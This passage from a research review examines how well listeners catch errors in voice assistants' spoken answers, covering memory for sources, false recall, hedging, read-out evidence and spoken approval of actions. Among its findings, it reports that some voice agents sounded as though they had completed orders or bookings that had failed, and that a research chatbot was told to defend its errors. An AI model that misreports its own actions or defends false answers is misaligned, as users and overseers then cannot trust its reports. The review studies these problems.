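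People are good at remembering who said what in a live conversation. *Remembering conversation in group settings* reports that when people correctly recalled an idea and attributed it to someone, speakers named the right person 96.5% of the time and the people they were addressing 96.1%. Those who only overheard the conversation were right 90.0% of the time, so they were wrong more than twice as often. Someone who overhears a relative questioning a smart speaker is in a similar position.

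People would probably score lower than this in conversations with an assistant. Members of a group have different voices and say different things about themselves, and both help listeners remember who was talking. An assistant reads a claim from a hospital's website and a claim from a supplement shop in the same voice, so the voice can't help the listener remember which claim came from which source.

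### When people forget that an assistant said it

People can treat a claim with caution if they remember that it came from an AI assistant, but those who remember only the claim may repeat it as confidently as something they learned at school.

Vraga and Bode (2026), in *I Don't Remember*, found that only 38% to 54% of people could recall the source of a correction to misinformation. Those who remembered the source as well as the message benefited substantially more from the correction. Forgetting that a false claim came from an AI assistant might remove a reason to doubt it. The figures for corrections are only a rough guide to how often people forget that a claim came from an assistant, because an assistant they talk to every day may be easier or harder to remember as a source than a stranger who corrects them.

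People can remember that an assistant said something and still believe it, though. Participants in Anderl and colleagues' study had little trust in voice assistants in general, yet they found Alexa's answers more credible than an encyclopedia's, even though they knew where the answers came from.

Repetition could make an error more believable. People tend to rate a written statement as truer when they have seen it before, probably because a familiar statement is easier to process. If speech works the same way, asking an assistant to repeat a sentence gives the listener a second chance to notice a mistake, but could make the claim seem truer if they miss it again. A claim that comes up in several conversations could also gain credibility, particularly if the listener forgets that it came from the same assistant each time and takes the repetition for independent confirmation.

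### Remembering words that nobody said

People can also remember something that was never there. Psychologists study this with lists of words, such as "butter", "knife" and "slice", that are all related to a word that isn't on the list, in this case "bread". Afterwards, many people are sure that "bread" was on the list. *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, a review of this research, reports that people are highly confident in these false memories, which can last for weeks or months. Warning people in advance makes them less common but doesn't eliminate them.

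In 1998, Rebekah Smith and Reed Hunt found that people more often remembered words that weren't on a list when they had heard the list than when they had read it. Smith and Engle (2011), in *Study Modality and False Recall*, count 12 published experiments with the same result on written recall tests and 11 on on-screen word recognition tests, although there have been exceptions.

Smith and Engle's second experiment gives a good idea of the size of the effect. In it, 97 students heard or read 72 words, one every 1.5 seconds, and then wrote down all they could remember. The words formed six groups of 12, and those in each group were related to a word that was not on the list. About half the students also had to identify tones or colours while they studied the words.

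| Attention and format | List words recalled | Missing words falsely recalled | Share of recalled words that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, heard | 22% | 34% | 11% |
| Full attention, read | 24% | 16% | 5% |
| Divided attention, heard | 12% | 26% | 15% |
| Divided attention, read | 10% | 23% | 16% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. With full attention, for example, an average listener wrote down 0.22 × 72 ≈ 16 words from the list and 0.34 × 6 ≈ 2 of the missing words, so about 2 in 18 were false, ignoring any other wrong words. An average reader wrote down 17 correct words and one false one. Listeners remembered nearly as many words as readers, but a larger share of the words they wrote down were false.

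Reading lost its advantage when students had a second task. In the first experiment, with 48 participants, reading helped only those with above-average working memory. They falsely recalled 21% of the missing words after reading and 39% after listening, while the others falsely recalled 32% after reading and 29% after listening. Seeing the words seems to protect readers from false memories only when they have some attention to spare.

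### Why reading protects against false memories

*The modality effect in false recognition* (Pierce, Gallo and colleagues, 2005) tested three explanations of how reading protects against false recognition. In the first experiment, 40 students studied 24 lists and then judged whether words on a screen had been on them. They wrongly recognised 44% of the missing words from lists they had heard and 32% from lists they had read. Their recognition of words that had been on the lists did not differ significantly between the two.

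Pierce and colleagues tested whether reading helps because readers notice, while studying, that they only thought of the missing word themselves. They used a second type of list, members of a category, which seldom brings the missing word to mind. If so, reading should have helped less with these lists, but it helped just as much.

In their second experiment, Pierce and colleagues tested people on the meaning of the lists rather than their exact words, and found no difference between the two formats. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that readers concentrate on individual words and take less notice of the theme. If they did, they should have done differently from listeners on this test too.

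They concluded that reading a list protects people against false memories at the time they are tested. Someone who has read a list expects to remember what each word looked like, and rejects a word that brings back no such memory. Listeners have a weaker check, since a word they only thought of may seem much like one they heard. This agrees with Johnson and colleagues' account, in which people judge where a memory came from by its qualities.

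The type of test matters too. *Presentation Modality and Mode of Recall in Verbal False Memory* reports that readers had fewer false memories than listeners when they wrote down the words they remembered, but not when they said them aloud. Writing may lead people to think about spelling, which readers can compare with the words they saw. The difference also disappeared when a task made listeners think about how the words were spelled.

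The effect reverses over short periods. *False recognition modality effects in short-term memory* (Lim and Goh, 2019) discusses earlier evidence that people tested almost immediately have fewer false memories after hearing words than after reading them. In *False Recognition in Short- and Long-Term Memory*, Goh and Lim (2019) tested the idea that the memory of a sound is distinctive at first but fades. When they made the heard words more distinctive, reading no longer had an advantage in long-term memory. A listener who checks a claim immediately may therefore be no worse off than a reader, but the driver who waits until the evening might be.

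The percentages don't carry over to real answers, because researchers choose these lists for how reliably they mislead people, and an assistant speaks in sentences. But some answers resemble the lists. A person who hears that a medicine can cause nausea, dizziness and tiredness might later remember the assistant mentioning headaches too.

False memory could also hide omissions. In Lee and colleagues' study, most of Grok's spoken replies to an injured person left out advice to get medical care. Such advice fits the topic so well that some listeners might remember hearing it when they hadn't. They would then have no reason to think anything was missing, and later checking what they remembered wouldn't reveal the omission.

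### Older listeners

*The auditory trap* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that hearing words causes more false memories in older people than in younger ones. The experiment included 29 students (average age 19) and 10 older adults (average age 75), all native Mandarin speakers with normal hearing. They heard or read a list of related words and then decided whether one more word had been on it, while electrodes recorded their brain activity.

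After reading, the older adults wrongly accepted 14% of the related words that hadn't been on the list, about the same as the students' 15%. After listening, the older adults' rate rose to 49%, while the students' rate stayed fairly stable. The older adults also tended to take longer to reject a false word than to accept one (4.2 seconds versus 3.4), so a quick answer from them didn't mean they were right.

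The recordings may show why. Between 600 and 800 milliseconds after a spoken word, the students' brain activity differed between true and false memories. Zhao and colleagues associate this stage with checking a memory. They found no such difference in the older adults, and suggest that older people register something is wrong with a false word but can't complete the check.

The behavioural result is better supported than the explanation for it. The age groups differed significantly in false memories (p = .019), but the difference in late brain activity just missed significance (p = .055). With only ten older people, the recordings could easily have missed a real response. The article may also contain reporting errors, because this group's average scores on two screening tests, 28.11 and 27.26, can't be averages of ten whole numbers. The test word also came in the same format as the list,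 so the older adults' difficulty may have been in judging a spoken test word rather than in remembering a spoken list.

Smith and Engle describe an earlier experiment, from 2005, with a different result. Young adults had fewer false memories after reading than after listening, but older adults had about as many either way. Participants in that experiment had to recall a long list, whereas Zhao and colleagues' participants judged a single word straight after each short list. Reading might help older people only on the easier task, but establishing that would take a larger study. Until then, neither result is a firm basis for advising older people to avoid voice assistants.

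### One voice for many publishers

Sometimes a listener never learns the source. A page of search results shows each claim beside the name of the website it came from. A spoken assistant may combine several sites in one answer and read it all in the same voice. If it names a source, it may do so only once, so the listener has to work out which sentences came from that source. Judging from Gaiser and Utz's ratings, listeners don't seem to mind when it names no source.

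Users can even be unsure which company is responsible for an answer. Outside developers can publish voice applications for an assistant, as they do apps for a phone. Amazon calls these Skills, and Google called its version Actions. *Misinformation in Third-party Voice Applications* (Bispham, Sattar and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that users don't always realise they are talking to a third-party application. They may think a health claim comes from Amazon when it comes from an outside developer.

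Bispham and colleagues built a chatbot to talk to 590 Actions and 1,022 Skills that offered facts, then checked the transcripts for misinformation. They found 17 cases. Four Actions gave the average Indian meal as 100 calories, and one Skill gave misleading figures on suicide. Two Skills named chickenpox and rinderpest as the two diseases humanity has eradicated, but the first should be smallpox. That is the same kind of mistake as putting Moses on the Ark, and many listeners who know about smallpox would probably miss it.

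The 17 cases are about 1% of the applications, but this isn't a reliable error rate because some of the Skills never opened and the researchers chose applications that were easy to test. They also counted opinions presented as facts, such as an Action's statement that Christianity is based on fear.

The results when the chatbot asked for a Skill by name are more worrying for source memory. Seven of the eight Skills that gave misinformation had opened in place of the one the researchers wanted. The researchers discovered this by checking their developer account afterwards, which an ordinary user has little reason to do. A user could therefore correctly remember which Skill they had asked for and still be wrong about which one had answered.

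Checking applications before publication doesn't fully solve the problem, because they run on the developers' own servers, and a developer can change an application's answers after Amazon or Google has approved it. Someone who goes back to check a claim might then hear a different answer, with no way to tell whether they had misremembered the first one or the application had changed.

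## Ways to make spoken errors easier to catch

A remedy works only if it addresses the reason the listener missed the error. Text on a screen saves a listener from remembering an answer, and slower speech may make a word easier to hear, but neither shows the listener that the word is wrong. In the most promising experiment on spoken answers, a synthetic voice gave an answer and then read out one sentence of evidence. People judged those answers about as well by ear as on a screen. The evidence for most other remedies comes from studies of dictation or on-screen chatbots, or from people's opinions of what would help.

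### Showing the words as well

When a voice product also displays its answer, the user can look back at a number instead of remembering it. The audio may still help someone who is reading. In Clinton-Lisell's 2023 meta-analysis of 30 studies with 1,945 participants, people understood slightly more when they read while listening than when they only read (g = 0.18), but the benefit depended on who controlled the pace.

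| Who set the pace for people who only read | g | 95% range | Readers whom an average person with audio outscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter | 0.41 | 0.13 to 0.70 | 66% |
| The reader | 0.06 | −0.07 to 0.19 | 52% |

Clinton-Lisell suggests that people who can't set their own pace usually see less text at once, which makes it harder to connect a sentence with an earlier one. Hearing the words as well may partly make up for this, but people who can already move around the text don't need the help.

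These studies can't show how much a listener gains from text, because everyone in them had text to read. But they fit with comparisons of reading and listening, in which readers benefited from controlling the pace. An assistant that leaves its whole answer on the screen should therefore help more than one whose captions disappear as it speaks.

Hearing a text while reading it can also hurt comprehension. In a 1985 experiment that Clinton-Lisell includes, 48 college students read some texts at their own pace and others while keeping up with a recording. They did considerably worse on inferential questions with the recording (g = −0.66). Someone checking a difficult answer on a screen might do better with the voice muted.

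The main cost of text is that people have to look at it, so a driver can only check a saved transcript afterwards.

### Proofreading by ear

Some writers have a computer read their drafts aloud because they can easily miss a missing or repeated word in a text they know well. The voice reads every word, including any the writer skipped. This probably works best with the draft in view, and it can't reveal an error that sounds right, such as "their" for "there".

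The closest experimental evidence comes from dictation, where people have to find mistakes by ear alone. Hong and Findlater (2018), in *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction*, report four studies in which people listened to a synthetic voice reading speech recognition transcripts of dictated text. In the first, listeners missed more than half of the errors. In the other three, pauses between words helped people identify errors, playback at 300 words a minute made them worse at it, and repeating the speech made no difference.

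Pauses make every sentence longer, including the correct ones. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* tests a way to reduce this added time. Speech recognition software gives each result a confidence score, which estimates how likely the transcription is to be right. The researchers used the score to slow down only the sentences with low scores, or to play a one-second beep before them. Each of the 48 participants recorded 40 short phrases, heard each result once and said whether it matched the original.

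| Playback | Correct verdicts | Time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at 200 words a minute | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Everything at 140 words a minute | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Only doubtful sentences at 140 words a minute | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| A beep before doubtful sentences | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Slowing the doubtful sentences was better than slowing everything (85% vs. 76%), and this was the only statistically significant difference. It may not have been better than normal playback (p = .1). Slowing the doubtful sentences made playback 7% longer than normal, while the other two changes made it 20% longer.

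The 85% score for verdicts overstates how many errors people caught, because it includes all the sentences that contained no error. When people had to point to the mistakes, they found only 49% of them across the four conditions. They found 62% of missing words and 49% of wrong words, but just 2% of words that the software had added.

The slower speech was also a clue to which sentences had errors. In a pilot test, the chosen threshold flagged 85% of the sentences with errors and 25% of those without. A person who called every slow sentence wrong would have been right 75% to 85% of the time without listening to the words. But the beep provided the same clue, and people who heard it scored only 79%. Either people paid less attention to the beep than to the slower speech, or the slower speech also made the words easier to hear.

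### Why a misheard word differs from a false claim

Slower playback may help people notice errors in a sentence they dictated, because they know what it should say. It doesn't help listeners who have no correct version of a claim to compare it with.

A speech recogniser's score reflects its confidence in which words the person said. An assistant would also need a reliable estimate of whether its own answer is true, because it can recognise every word of a question and still answer wrongly. The dictation experiment supports drawing attention to the doubtful parts of an answer, if the assistant can identify them.

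### Saying how sure the assistant is

A hedge such as "I'm not certain, but" gives the listener a reason to examine a claim that otherwise sounds fine. Its value depends on which claims the assistant hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers first hedged exactly the AI statements that were wrong. Acceptance of these statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed (79% and 74%).

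They then placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty. About 69% of the hedges were on errors, and acceptance of those errors fell only from 57% to 41%. When a hedge was on a correct statement, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of errors without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the absence of a hedge as a good sign. The researchers report no statistically significant differences for the model's own hedges, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show how misplaced hedges could lead users to reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

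González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, tested whether people judge a computer's spoken answers better when they also hear how confident it is. They gave people 40 factual questions with the computer's answers, about half of them wrong. People earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one and gained nothing by rejecting an answer. Those who heard only the answer made the right decision 57% of the time, not much better than guessing. When the voice also gave its confidence as a percentage, people were right 68% of the time.

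The researchers had adjusted the percentages to match how often the system was right. Since gains and losses were equal, people should have accepted any answer above 50% and rejected the rest, unless they knew better, but they didn't always do so. One answer that misled people, with a stated confidence of 37%, was that Saint Anthony of Padua is the patron saint of adoptive parents.

An assistant could also express doubt through its tone. About half of the people who heard bare answers and left useful comments wanted the voice to change with the system's certainty. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) reviews research on what makes a speaker sound confident. Speech sounds more confident when it is faster, louder and lower-pitched, with falling intonation and fewer, shorter pauses. The same cues work in synthetic voices. But most of this research measured how confident the speaker sounded, not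 whether listeners were better at judging the information.

Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *Voicing Uncertainty*, came closer to a practical test. They gave 218 people an uncertain temperature forecast as speech, text or a graph, and asked them to decide whether to salt a road. Salting cost $1,000 of an imaginary budget, and leaving a road unsalted on a freezing night cost $3,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. In the spoken forecasts, the synthetic voice slowed down for numbers and for hedges such as "could potentially".

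Listeners made fewer sensible decisions than readers who were given the same words, and more often took the risk of not salting. They were also slightly more confident in their decisions (85.5 versus 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100). Stokes and colleagues had also found riskier decisions after speech in an earlier experiment.

The result doesn't show that slowing the hedges did any harm, because nobody heard the forecasts without the slowing. The voice also lowered its pitch on the hedges, which may have sent a mixed signal, since a lower pitch tends to make a speaker sound more confident. The forecasts contained no false statements, so the experiment measured how people use uncertainty rather than whether they catch errors.

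Speech may also weaken a hedge that would seem clear in print. In *Um, er* (2016), people heard one extract from an interview about physics and read a transcript of another, with the formats swapped for some participants. Every participant thought the speaker sounded more certain in the recording than in the transcript. The speaker was human, and transcripts can make ordinary hesitation look worse than it sounds, so the result may not apply to an assistant's scripted hedge. Still, the result is a reason to test the wording of a warning aloud instead of copying it from a text product.

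Hedges might also work better before a claim than after it. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024), in a paper on how to study spoken search, describe research in which listeners began judging a speaker at the start of an utterance and this first impression could influence their final decision. So a listener may take "this may be out of date" more seriously if it comes first. No 2025 or 2026 experiment appears to have tested this, or to have compared spoken and written hedges on an assistant's true and false answers.

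### Adding one sentence of evidence

González and colleagues found a larger benefit when the system gave a reason for its spoken answer. Some people heard the Wikipedia sentence that the answer came from, in a reply that took about 15 seconds in total. Others heard the whole passage, which took 30 to 40 seconds, or a human-written summary that was as long as the single sentence but contained more information. All of these replies also gave the system's confidence and the title of the Wikipedia article. Another group saw the sentence on a screen, and one more saw the passage on a screen. Each group had 75 people.

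| Format and content | Right decisions | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken, answer only | 57.2% | – | – |
| Spoken, with confidence | 68.1% | 40% | 76% |
| Spoken, with summary | 71.3% | – | – |
| Spoken, with one sentence | 75.6% | 34% | 85% |
| Spoken, with whole passage | 70.4% | – | – |
| On screen, with one sentence | 74.7% | 32% | 81% |
| On screen, with whole passage | 77.6% | 30% | 85% |

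The last column follows from the other two, on the assumption that exactly half the answers were correct:

Correct answers accepted = 2 × right decisions − 100% + wrong answers accepted

Adding the sentence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious. They accepted fewer of the wrong answers and more of the right ones. In signal detection terms, sensitivity rose from about 0.97 with confidence alone to about 1.46 with the sentence, while response bias changed little (0.23 and 0.32).

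Listeners did about as well as readers when they were given one sentence of evidence, but about 7 points worse when they were given the whole passage (p < .01). Listening was a disadvantage only when the reply was long, as in Leahy and Sweller's lessons. Nearly 65% of listeners thought the passage was too long, while more than 85% of readers thought it was the right length.

Shortening a reply doesn't help if it means packing more into each sentence. The summary took no longer than the single sentence, but it wasn't significantly better than stating the confidence alone (p = .4), and more people found it long. González and colleagues suggest that dense speech leaves listeners too little time to take in each piece of information.

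Evidence can mislead people too. In 60% to 65% of the errors that González and colleagues analysed, the explanation sounded plausible but didn't answer the question. The sentence about Saint Anthony, for instance, described him as a Portuguese priest and friar but didn't mention adoptive parents. Another 30% to 35% involved words shared by the question and the evidence. When asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30 and cited a sentence that began "A total of 30 teams play in the National League". The rest of the sentence showed that the total included the American League and that each league has 15 teams. A listener who stopped paying attention halfway through would have heard something that seemed to confirm the answer.

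The 2020 system copied its evidence from real Wikipedia articles. A language model can write its own explanation, which may be as false as the answer it supports. The researchers also removed questions where the answer was correct but the evidence failed to support it, which made the evidence more useful than it would be in practice. The experiment therefore supports reading out a short passage from a real source more than asking an assistant to explain its answer.

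In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding an explanation, a breakdown or both to AI advice made people follow it more often without helping them tell when it was wrong. The advice was wrong a quarter of the time, so people would have scored 75% by always following it. They responded correctly in 61.8% of cases with the plain advice and 66.9% with both additions. Overall, they rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice.

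González and colleagues suggest that their result may have been better because their evidence gave people new information, whereas many explanations only highlight information that people already have in front of them.

### Naming the source aloud

Naming a source aloud takes only a few seconds and could help listeners decide how much to believe a claim and where to check it later. Little research isolates its effect, however. González and colleagues' explanations all named Wikipedia, so their results can't separate the effect of naming a source from the effect of giving evidence. Gaiser and Utz's listeners believed answers that named no source about as much as those that named a reputable one, so leaving out the source is unlikely to make people more cautious.

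Research on text gives some reason for caution about citing sources aloud. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compares four ways of showing citations in an AI search tool with a version that had none. The design had little effect on how credible people found the information, but keeping the sources in a sidebar made people agree more with claims about the topic. Visible sources can therefore make an answer more persuasive without making anyone check it. A spoken source could do the same, perhaps more easily, because a listener can't glance at the page to see whether it supports the claim.

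In *Navigating misinformation in voice messages*, Hartwig, Sandler and Reuter (2024) built a program that extracts 35 possible warning signs from voice messages on services such as WhatsApp. The signs concern the words, the sound or the person who made the message. Twenty members of the public found signs about the content or its creator more useful than abstract features of the recording. This suggests that a warning should name the doubtful claim or its source rather than display a general score.

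People are poor judges of what helps them. At least 80% of González and colleagues' participants found the stated confidence and every kind of explanation helpful, even though some worked much better than others. Half of those who heard only the answer found that helpful too. In the dictation experiment, selective slowing produced the highest score, but people were least likely to say that errors were easy to identify with it.

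### Replaying, pausing and breaking up an answer

Replay is meant to make up for speech being transient, but people don't use it much. Stokes and colleagues gave listeners an audio player and paid a small bonus for good decisions, yet people played the forecast only once in 69% of cases and twice in 22%. Clinton-Lisell notes that in some studies, people who had audio with their text went back over the text less often than people who had only the text.

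Hearing a sentence again may not help much. Hong and Findlater's listeners did not find more errors when the speech was repeated. A replay may make an unclear word clearer, but it probably won't make a plausible false claim sound less plausible.

Pauses have better support, because they give people time to think before the next words. Hong and Findlater tested pauses between words, which would make a long answer tedious. A pause after each claim would take less time and keep each sentence sounding natural, but the dictation studies don't show whether it would help. As an idea for research, Ji and colleagues propose slowing down for controversial opinions so that listeners can consider the different sides. The dictation results suggest slowing only the passages that need it.

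An assistant could also give a short answer first and offer more detail. González and colleagues recommend this. For several of their formats, between 10% and 35% of the people who commented wanted more detail only when the system was unsure. This approach would keep most replies short, but it relies on the listener to ask for more, and someone who notices nothing wrong with the short answer has little reason to ask.

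Other advice on spoken answers is about making them pleasant to hear. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of research on search by conversation, lists guidelines from a study of spoken search results. They recommend varying intonation and avoiding abbreviations and repeated terms. The study measured which results people preferred, so it doesn't show whether the guidelines help people notice mistakes.

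### Getting people to check

Listeners who know nothing about a subject have to check another source to catch a false answer, and many people don't check even when it is easy. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult questions with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. A button below each answer opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

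Of the 199 people, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. How often they checked did not detectably differ between right and wrong chatbot answers (p = .92). People were more likely to check if they trusted chatbots less or thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Most people therefore seemed to check or not check out of habit, rather than singling out the wrong answers.

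Checking websites didn't make people more accurate either. This may be because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results were confusing. For example, when asked which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people, the chatbot answered the Anopheles mosquito, but the correct answer was a particular tigress. Web searches might well have helped more on easier questions. Consulting another AI tool was associated with slightly higher accuracy.

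Checking a spoken answer would take more effort than checking a written one. The participants had the question, the answer and the search button on one page. A person listening to a smart speaker has to find another device, remember what the assistant said and type it in. Reading out web addresses is unlikely to solve this. Even when the chatbot's answers included clickable links, only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited were ones it had linked to. Sending the claim and its source to the user's phone would remove the need to remember them, but people who never check would probably ignore the message too.

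Yazan and colleagues also tested a friendlier chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, the friendly style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it (p = .03). The effect was similar when the chatbot was right, though this narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Friendliness therefore seems to have made people more agreeable in general rather than worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A voice can convey warmth through tone as well as words, so a plainer manner might make listeners a little less likely to accept errors. They might also accept fewer correct answers, and many would probably enjoy the assistant less.

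The easiest way to check an answer by voice is to ask the assistant a follow-up question. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who sent the chatbot more messages were slightly more accurate overall, but the benefit was not clear when its first answer was wrong (p = .11). Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, found that some people hesitated over a false answer, questioned the chatbot, then accepted the answer anyway. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors, which would make follow-up questions less useful than usual. Even without that instruction, a second answer from the same model isn't independent evidence. Asking for a figure's source gives the listener something to check elsewhere, while asking "Are you sure?" may only produce reassurance.

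Liu and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Their 77 participants used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen, and the chatbot's answers contained planted errors. The researchers recorded mouse and keyboard activity and used software to find recurring patterns in it. People who kept more of the errors copied and pasted often, and returned to the chatbot for each small decision. People who kept fewer errors tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they pasted.

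If software could detect overreliance as it happened, it could warn only the people who needed it. A voice conversation has no scrolling or pasting to track. A voice assistant could record interruptions, requests to repeat something and the delay before a reply, but there seems to be no evidence that these reveal overreliance. Silence is especially ambiguous because the listener may be agreeing, thinking or no longer paying attention. Ji and colleagues suggest measuring listeners' brain activity with wearable sensors, which may be useful in a laboratory but is impractical for everyday use at home.

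Several of the more careful participants said they had formed a rough idea of the answer before turning to the chatbot, a habit that would be easy to adopt by voice. For example, a cook could guess the safe temperature for chicken before asking. Even a vague guess of "seventy-something" takes only a few seconds and would make an answer of 54 stand out. Liu and colleagues observed this habit rather than assigning it, so it may simply be something that careful people do. An experiment could test whether guessing helps by asking half of a group of listeners to guess before each answer.

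## What human oversight by listening can achieve

For spoken answers, it is useful to define human oversight of an AI system narrowly, as a person noticing a wrong output in time to reject or correct it. If an AI tells a cook to use 54 degrees, and the cook learns that this was too low only when a guest gets a stomach ache, the cook has found the error too late for this to count as oversight.

People oversee spoken AI output in three roles. Ordinary users hear an answer and decide whether to use it. Workers may have to approve an assistant's advice or action aloud, such as when a technician with both hands in a machine says "yes" before the assistant orders a part. Paid raters judge spoken answers, and AI companies use their judgements to train or evaluate models. A missed error leaves a user with one wrong answer, but if a rater misses it, the rater's judgement may help train a model that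 gives similar answers to many people.

### How many errors get past a listener

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them contain an error. (Real error rates vary widely between products and kinds of question.) If people catch errors and raise false alarms at the rates in Geipel and Keysar's trivia experiment, the results are:

| | Reading | Listening |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 53 | 43 |
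| Errors that pass | 47 | 57 |
| Correct answers rejected | 27 | 36 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 66% | 54% |

Listeners miss about a fifth more errors than readers do. Their objections are also less reliable, and become even less so as the assistant improves. If 10 of 1,000 answers contained errors, listeners would catch about 4 of them and wrongly reject about 40 correct answers, so about nine in ten objections would be mistaken. A listener who learned this from experience might reasonably stop objecting.

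The assistant's error rate can easily matter more than how well listeners catch errors. If the assistant made 150 errors in speech for every 100 in writing, listeners would miss 86 and readers would miss 47. About three quarters of the 39 additional missed errors would come from the assistant making more errors, and the rest from listeners catching a smaller share of them.

Those catch rates come from people who were paying attention to questions about fairly well-known facts. For everyday use, the calculation needs two more factors:

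Errors caught = errors × share heard attentively × share the person knows enough to judge × share noticed

The percentages below are assumptions, not measurements. We assume that readers pay attention to 90% of answers and busy listeners to 70%, and that either group could recognise only 30% of the errors as false, because people mostly ask about things they don't know.

| Who is checking | Attention | Knowledge | Noticing | Caught, out of 100 errors |
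|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 90% | 30% | 53% | 14 |
| Listener | 70% | 30% | 43% | 9 |
| Listener who notices as well as a reader | 70% | 30% | 53% | 11 |
| Listener with perfect attention | 100% | 30% | 43% | 13 |
| Listener who notices every error they could recognise | 70% | 30% | 100% | 21 |
| Listener who always knows enough | 70% | 100% | 43% | 30 |

On these assumptions, knowledge matters most. People would catch 5 more errors in 100 if they read the answers instead of listening to them, and 21 more if they kept listening but knew enough to judge every answer. The share of errors caught is the product of the shares that pass each step, so the step with the lowest share has the most room for improvement. If people could judge more than 43% of the errors, noticing would become the weakest step instead. This is the case for contradictions, which people can catch without outside knowledge.

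The calculation counts some ignorance twice, because a few of Geipel and Keysar's participants didn't know the facts either. Correcting this would raise most figures by about a quarter, but knowledge would still matter most.

### Why the laboratory rates probably flatter everyone

The participants in the trivia experiment knew to expect errors, and a third of the questions contained one. Users of an assistant that is right nineteen times out of twenty have much less reason to stay alert, whether they read or listen. The participants also needed only to click to object, while a user has to interrupt the conversation and then find the right answer.

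The detection rates may be too low in one respect. The researchers chose wrong words that fit the topic, but many real mistakes are cruder and so easier to notice. These cruder mistakes will probably become rarer as language models improve.

### Approving an action by voice

Assistants increasingly act for people as well as answer their questions. Sood (2026) reports in *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* that Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can now handle more than 100 tasks through conversation in its app and website, such as skipping a subscription delivery or changing where a driver leaves a parcel. Wilmot (2026) reports in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* that Amazon's Echo speakers can book holidays.

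People who approve an action can check it against what they wanted, which people who ask for a fact can't do. Someone who asked for a flight on the 14th can reject one on the 15th without any special knowledge. That would raise the knowledge figure in the calculation above to nearly 100%. But a booking also involves prices, times and cancellation terms that the person may not have specified, and the shoppers in Park and colleagues' study remembered prices poorly after hearing them.

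A harder problem is that the person hears the assistant describe an action but doesn't see it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, provides evidence on this in *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), which compares live voice calls. Paid participants attempt the same task, such as ordering a takeaway, with two unnamed models and choose the conversation they preferred. When a task requires an action, the company also checks whether the model made the correct final request to the ordering or booking software.

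The model people liked most, a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed only 74.6% of those tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed 94.7% but ranked ninth on preference. On the usual scale for preference scores, the gap between the two means that people would choose Gemini over Grok about 69% of the time. The preferred models tended to reply quickly and sound natural. Artificial Analysis notes that some conversations sounded as though the model had completed the action when the final request had failed.

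Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* shows the same mismatch. The rankings of its 21 systems by preference and by task success have a correlation of about 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With so few systems, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance.

These figures show that a caller's satisfaction is weak evidence that the task was done. A confirmation sent by the airline or the shop would be better evidence than the assistant's own statement, because it comes from the system that holds the booking or order. The figures don't show how many participants were fooled, since some may have known that a task had failed and still preferred the more pleasant call. The preference scores also include conversations that required no action.

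No published experiment appears to have measured how often people say "yes" to a wrong purchase, message or other action that an assistant reads out to them. Until one does, the safest assumption is probably that spoken approval works best for short requests whose details the person chose, and worst for long requests full of figures.

### What raters of spoken models hear

Raters work under better conditions than users because they have time, they are paid to judge, and several of them can judge the same answer. However, they don't always judge spoken answers by listening to them.

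In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) at the University of Southern California and Amazon collected raters' preferences on more than 20,000 pairs of spoken answers. Raters could only listen, and they had to hear both answers in full before choosing. The researchers then used these choices to train language models to give answers better suited to speech.

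Other projects mix sound and text. In *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), people on a chat platform vote between two spoken replies during their own conversations. They must hear at least three seconds of each reply, about eight words at a narrator's pace, and a transcript appears beside the audio. Visual formatting, such as lists and bold type, influenced votes on spoken replies about a quarter as much as votes on written ones. Gosai and colleagues conclude that people mainly judge the audio but still consult the transcript.

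Voters can also say they disliked the losing reply because the model misheard them, its response was insufficient, or it sounded worse. None of these options specifically covers a false statement, so the results can't show how often people voted against one.

Some evaluations depend even more on text. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, 11 people checked an automatic judge's verdicts and could see its written evidence. They agreed with the judge on 82.6% of verdicts and with each other on 79.3%. Seeing the written evidence may have made them more likely to agree with the judge. To simulate human preferences, *AudioJudge* (2025) converted conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on written answers, into synthetic speech. It also includes 508 judgements of actual spoken replies, made by four people.

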